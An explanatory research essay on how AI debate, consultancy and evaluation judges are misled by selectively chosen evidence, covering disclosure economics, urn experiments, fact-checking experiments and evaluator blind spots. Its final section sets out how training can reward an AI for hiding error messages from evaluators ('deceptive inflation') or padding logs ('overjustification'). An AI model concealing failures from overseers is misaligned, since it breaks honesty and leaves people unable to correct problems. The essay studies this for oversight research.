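Real stories are harder to judge than the example because the judge doesn't know how many relevant passages there are, and some are much stronger evidence than others. A dishonest consultant may have four weak passages to offer while an honest one has a single decisive sentence. The judge can learn from a consultant's failure to produce more evidence only with some idea of how much an honest consultant would have.

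### What economists know about interested parties

Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly with businesses in place of consultants. Suppose that restaurants can choose whether to post their hygiene grades and can't fake them. The cleanest one posts its grade, because otherwise customers would lump it in with the rest. Customers now think less of the restaurants that haven't posted, so the next cleanest does better by posting too. This continues until all but the dirtiest have posted. Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens without a law requiring disclosure, as long as customers assume that a missing grade is a bad one.

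Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, uses "scepticism" to mean the receiver's assumption that any incomplete disclosure hides something unfavourable to the sender. His main result is that receivers become more sceptical when they expect the sender to have more evidence. In a story experiment, a judge who knows that the consultant has read the whole text should therefore hold a thin case against the consultant.

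Unravelling breaks down when the sender can't show everything. In Paul Milgrom's 1981 model of this case, the sender has many pieces of evidence but can show only a few. The sender shows the most favorable ones, and a sensible receiver discounts them according to how many there were to choose from. The consultant with three passages and any debater with a quotation limit are in the same position as this sender.

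Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker needs to hear from a competing party. A single interested party may be enough if the decision-maker understands everyone's motives and knows which facts matter. If not, adding a competing party generally isn't enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

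In debate, the two sides' interests are directly opposed. If each debater shows three of the ten passages to support their answer, even a judge who thinks the passages were chosen at random gives each answer a 50% chance, which is correct at that stage. If the debate continues, and one side runs out after three passages while the other produces a fourth, this judge is also right to favour the side with four, because an answer with only three supporting passages could not have produced another. An opponent therefore keeps the judge from being misled even before the debate reveals anything about the truth. This comparison assumes that both debaters find their best passages, which debaters in the story experiments often failed to do.

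*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) shows that genuine evidence can mislead even in court, where both sides usually appear, if a litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence indicates at face value. The same condition holds when someone who has read a whole story quotes two ambiguous lines from it.

### Students guessing the colour of an urn

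Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested Milgrom's model with 414 students from two universities in New York. A computerised urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D, with As making up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one.

A student playing the sender saw the urn's colour and a pool of randomly drawn balls, then chose which balls to show. The receiver saw those balls and gave a probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this probability was, whatever the true colour, and receivers earned more for being accurate. The sender could show either one ball or three, and the pool held either that same number of balls, ten or fifty. Both players knew the size of the pool and how many balls could be shown. After every round, each pair saw the urn's colour and the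 whole pool. The researchers analysed the last 15 of 30 rounds, when the students had plenty of experience.

A single ball drawn at random and marked A makes the red urn 82% likely, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers guessed 82% on average. But fifty balls from the yellow urn have over a 99% chance of including at least one A, so if the sender has fifty balls and always shows the best one, an A is almost no evidence for the red urn. Receivers still guessed 64%, when the red urn was only about 50% likely.

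The results for senders who could show three balls distinguish how much information the evidence contained from how much people learned from it. Informativeness here is the correlation between the guess and the urn's true colour.

| Balls the sender chose from | Informativeness for an ideal receiver | Informativeness for the actual receivers | Average overestimate of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5 points |
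| 10 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5 points |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12 points |

An ideal receiver would have learned more from three balls chosen out of ten than from three out of three, as Di Tillio and colleagues' theory allows. The students gained almost nothing from the larger pool. When the pool grew to fifty, they became more sceptical, but only about two thirds as much as they should have. Farina and colleagues can explain this pattern by assuming that some receivers understand the selection and others take the evidence at face value, like the trusting judge in the ten-passage example.

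The figures would have been worse if every sender had tried to earn as much as possible. In the three-from-fifty version, 17% of senders mostly avoided showing misleading balls when the urn was yellow, and they earned less as a result. A consultant trained only to persuade might not hold back.

Another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, let senders reveal one or two attributes. When two were available, senders revealed more unfavourable information because they expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious. But receivers did not become more suspicious.

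These are the closest tests of how selected evidence misleads people, but Farina and colleagues had no group that guessed without seeing any balls, and a correlation can't show whether the guesses were better than always saying 50%. Urns are also simpler than stories. A judge can sometimes tell from a quotation that something is missing, but a student can't tell that by examining a ball.

### When a few checks made an AI judge worse

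A small 2026 experiment directly varied how much access judges had. The judges were AI models that could check facts instead of reading excerpts. The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated for three rounds. They held three debates per question, 318 in total.

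The judge read the finished debate but not the description. It could ask a limited number of questions of a third copy of the model, which had the description. Each question had to ask whether the description supported a particular statement from the debate. The third copy could answer yes, no, or that the description didn't address the statement.

The table shows how often the liar won. The stronger judge was the same model as the debaters, and the weaker one was the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

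| Checks allowed | Liar won, stronger judge | Liar won, weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

The researcher then read the debates that a judge had got right with no checks but wrong with some, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker had wrongly rejected it. One such statement was that an institution in the story had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checker answered no, when it should have answered that the text didn't address the statement.

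About 80% of the weaker judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the liar, and when the checker confirmed it, the judge decided that the liar had the better case. This resembles the trusting judge's error. Liars also say many true things, so one confirmed fact is poor evidence about which side is right, but the weaker judge took it as a sign that the debater was honest.

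In their analysis of when a person should accept an AI's claim, Zhang and colleagues describe how each extra unreliable check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a check passes a true claim 95% of the time, and a single failure is enough to reject the claim, a true claim survives five checks 77% of the time and twenty checks only 36% of the time. The stronger judge in the experiment didn't have to reject a claim after a single failure. With more replies to compare, it could give less weight to an odd one, which may be why its mistakes became rarer again.

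The initial rise in the liar's win rate is the best-supported part of the result. The liar beat the stronger judge in 6 of 318 debates with no checks and in 30 with two. Even if the three debates on each question counted as only one, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The rise from 18.6% to 26.1% with the weaker judge wouldn't pass the same test. The later recovery is also less certain. If the liar's true win rate at twenty checks were still 5.3%, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no liar win in 39 debates.

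The faulty checker is a bigger problem for generalising the result. If it caused 60% of the extra mistakes at two checks, the liar might have won about 5% of the time with a perfect checker, which is still above 1.9% but much less striking. The stronger judge also had almost no room to improve, since it was right 98% of the time from claims alone. Without a question-only baseline, nobody can tell whether the wording of the answers revealed the truth.

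The experiment shows that a few checks can hurt an AI judge that relies on them too much. It leaves open how often this would happen with a good checker and whether people would make the same mistakes. People might well notice that a confirmed fact is irrelevant, but they might also find a flat "no" from a fact-checker hard to ignore.

### The right tenth of a source and the wrong document

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that which part of a source AI judges see matters much more than how much of it they see. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in most of their tests. It looked for errors in answers that other models had written from retrieved documents, and the researchers compared the errors it reported with those human annotators had marked.

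| What the judge saw with the answer | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| An unrelated document of similar length | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

The unrelated document made the judge complain much more, and some of the extra complaints happened to identify real errors. Anyone who looked only at the share of errors found would have thought the document helped.

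In a separate test on 166 answers, the researchers gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. When the judge saw only the other 89% of the source, false complaints nearly tripled. It seems to have treated claims as unsupported because their support was in the part it couldn't see.

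Extra material did harm in one case, even though it was correct and relevant. Given only a news article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in summaries of that article. When it also had a good summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%, probably because it treated any sentence missing from that summary as an error. An ideal judge would have allowed for good summaries mentioning different things. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer.

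Partial access did little harm when the missing part was random. In another test, the judge gave feedback on whether responses met a list of requirements, and the model that had written the responses revised them. When the judge saw none of the requirements, revising with its feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 12 percentage points. The share rose by 4.2 points when the judge saw a random 63% of the requirements, and by 4.8 points when it saw all of them. It rose slightly more, by 5.9 points, when the model was told to revise without any feedback.

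The evidence is uneven. The figures for errors found depend on a second AI model deciding whether each complaint matches a marked error. Under a stricter matching rule, the judge without the source already found 95% of the errors, leaving little for the source to add. Counts of false complaints about error-free answers don't depend on this matching, since every complaint about those answers is wrong. The test with 11% of the source was run only once and missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set for it in advance. They report that only 32 of their 81 tested predictions met their targets.

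The 11% also came from a neutral search for relevant sentences. An interested party could choose the same amount of text but leave out the deciding evidence, as consultants did with human judges. The result therefore supports using short, well-chosen excerpts only when whoever chooses them has no stake in the verdict.

### Training on what evaluators can see

So far, the judge's reactions have not changed the evidence. In training, however, the AI learns from those reactions and can change what the judge sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people rate an AI's behaviour but see only part of it.

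In one simple example, an AI installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The AI can add a command that hides error messages. If an installation fails and the AI has hidden the error, the log contains nothing about it, so the evaluator can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Suppose the evaluator assigns a value of 0 to leaving the computer alone, −4 to a failed installation with a visible error, and −5 to a failed installation with a hidden error, because nobody knows to fix it. If the evaluator thinks that a blank log hides a failure with probability *p*, its average rating for a blank log is −5*p*, which is better than −4 whenever *p* is below 80%. Unless the evaluator is very suspicious, training therefore rewards the AI for hiding its errors, even though hiding them makes the outcome worse.

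Lang and colleagues prove that the problem always takes one of two forms. For any way of behaving, let *J* be its true average value, *J*obs the average value as it appears to the evaluator, *E*⁺ the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it and *E*⁻ the average underestimate. Then:

*J*obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Suppose the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator differs from the behaviour that is really best. The one that looks best has a higher *J*obs but a lower *J*, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. This means the evaluator overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. The researchers call the first *deceptive inflation*, and hiding error messages is an example. They call the second *overjustification*, where the AI does worse work to make sure the evaluator can see what it did. For instance, an AI might fill the log with details nobody wants because the evaluator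 would otherwise assume it had skipped a step. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the evaluator.

When an evaluator sees only part of what an AI does, too little suspicion encourages the AI to hide things, and too much encourages it to show off. An evaluator who saw nothing would make the training useless but would cause neither problem, because every behaviour would look the same and the ratings would give the AI no reason to prefer one over another.

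The gap between *J*obs and *J* disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI behaves. This is another form of the condition on Good's theorem, since such an evaluator would know how likely it was that a failure had occurred when the log was blank. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The condition is even harder to meet during training because the AI's behaviour keeps changing, so an evaluator who judged blank logs correctly in the first week could be far too trusting by the tenth.

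The researchers also tested whether a training method could correct for what the evaluator can't see. They used the software examples with simulated evaluators and gave the method the evaluators' exact beliefs. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in all four tests. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can't always work, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. The method therefore can't learn from the ratings which of the two the evaluator prefers.

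No people took part in these tests. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment on hurried readers as evidence that real training produces this kind of deception, but that experiment is weak support because of its missing story text.

### What remains untested with people

Experiments with human judges don't show that selected quotations usually leave people worse off than none. Khan and colleagues' human judges, for example, did much better after a consultancy (78%) than with only the question (60%). People can weigh the content of real passages, and they don't simply count the passages as the trusting judge does.

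In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human consultants, judges' log score, which takes confidence into account, averaged about −1.04 even before the deduction for extra rounds. By that measure, judges who saw quotations and arguments did no better than someone who sees nothing, who would score −1. The −1 is calculated, because the experiment had no group without access.

No published experiment seems to have varied what people are told about how an AI's passages were chosen. Nobody seems to have repeated the limited-checks experiment with human judges either, or tested whether people tend to treat a claim as false when its support is in the part they can't see, as the AI judges did.
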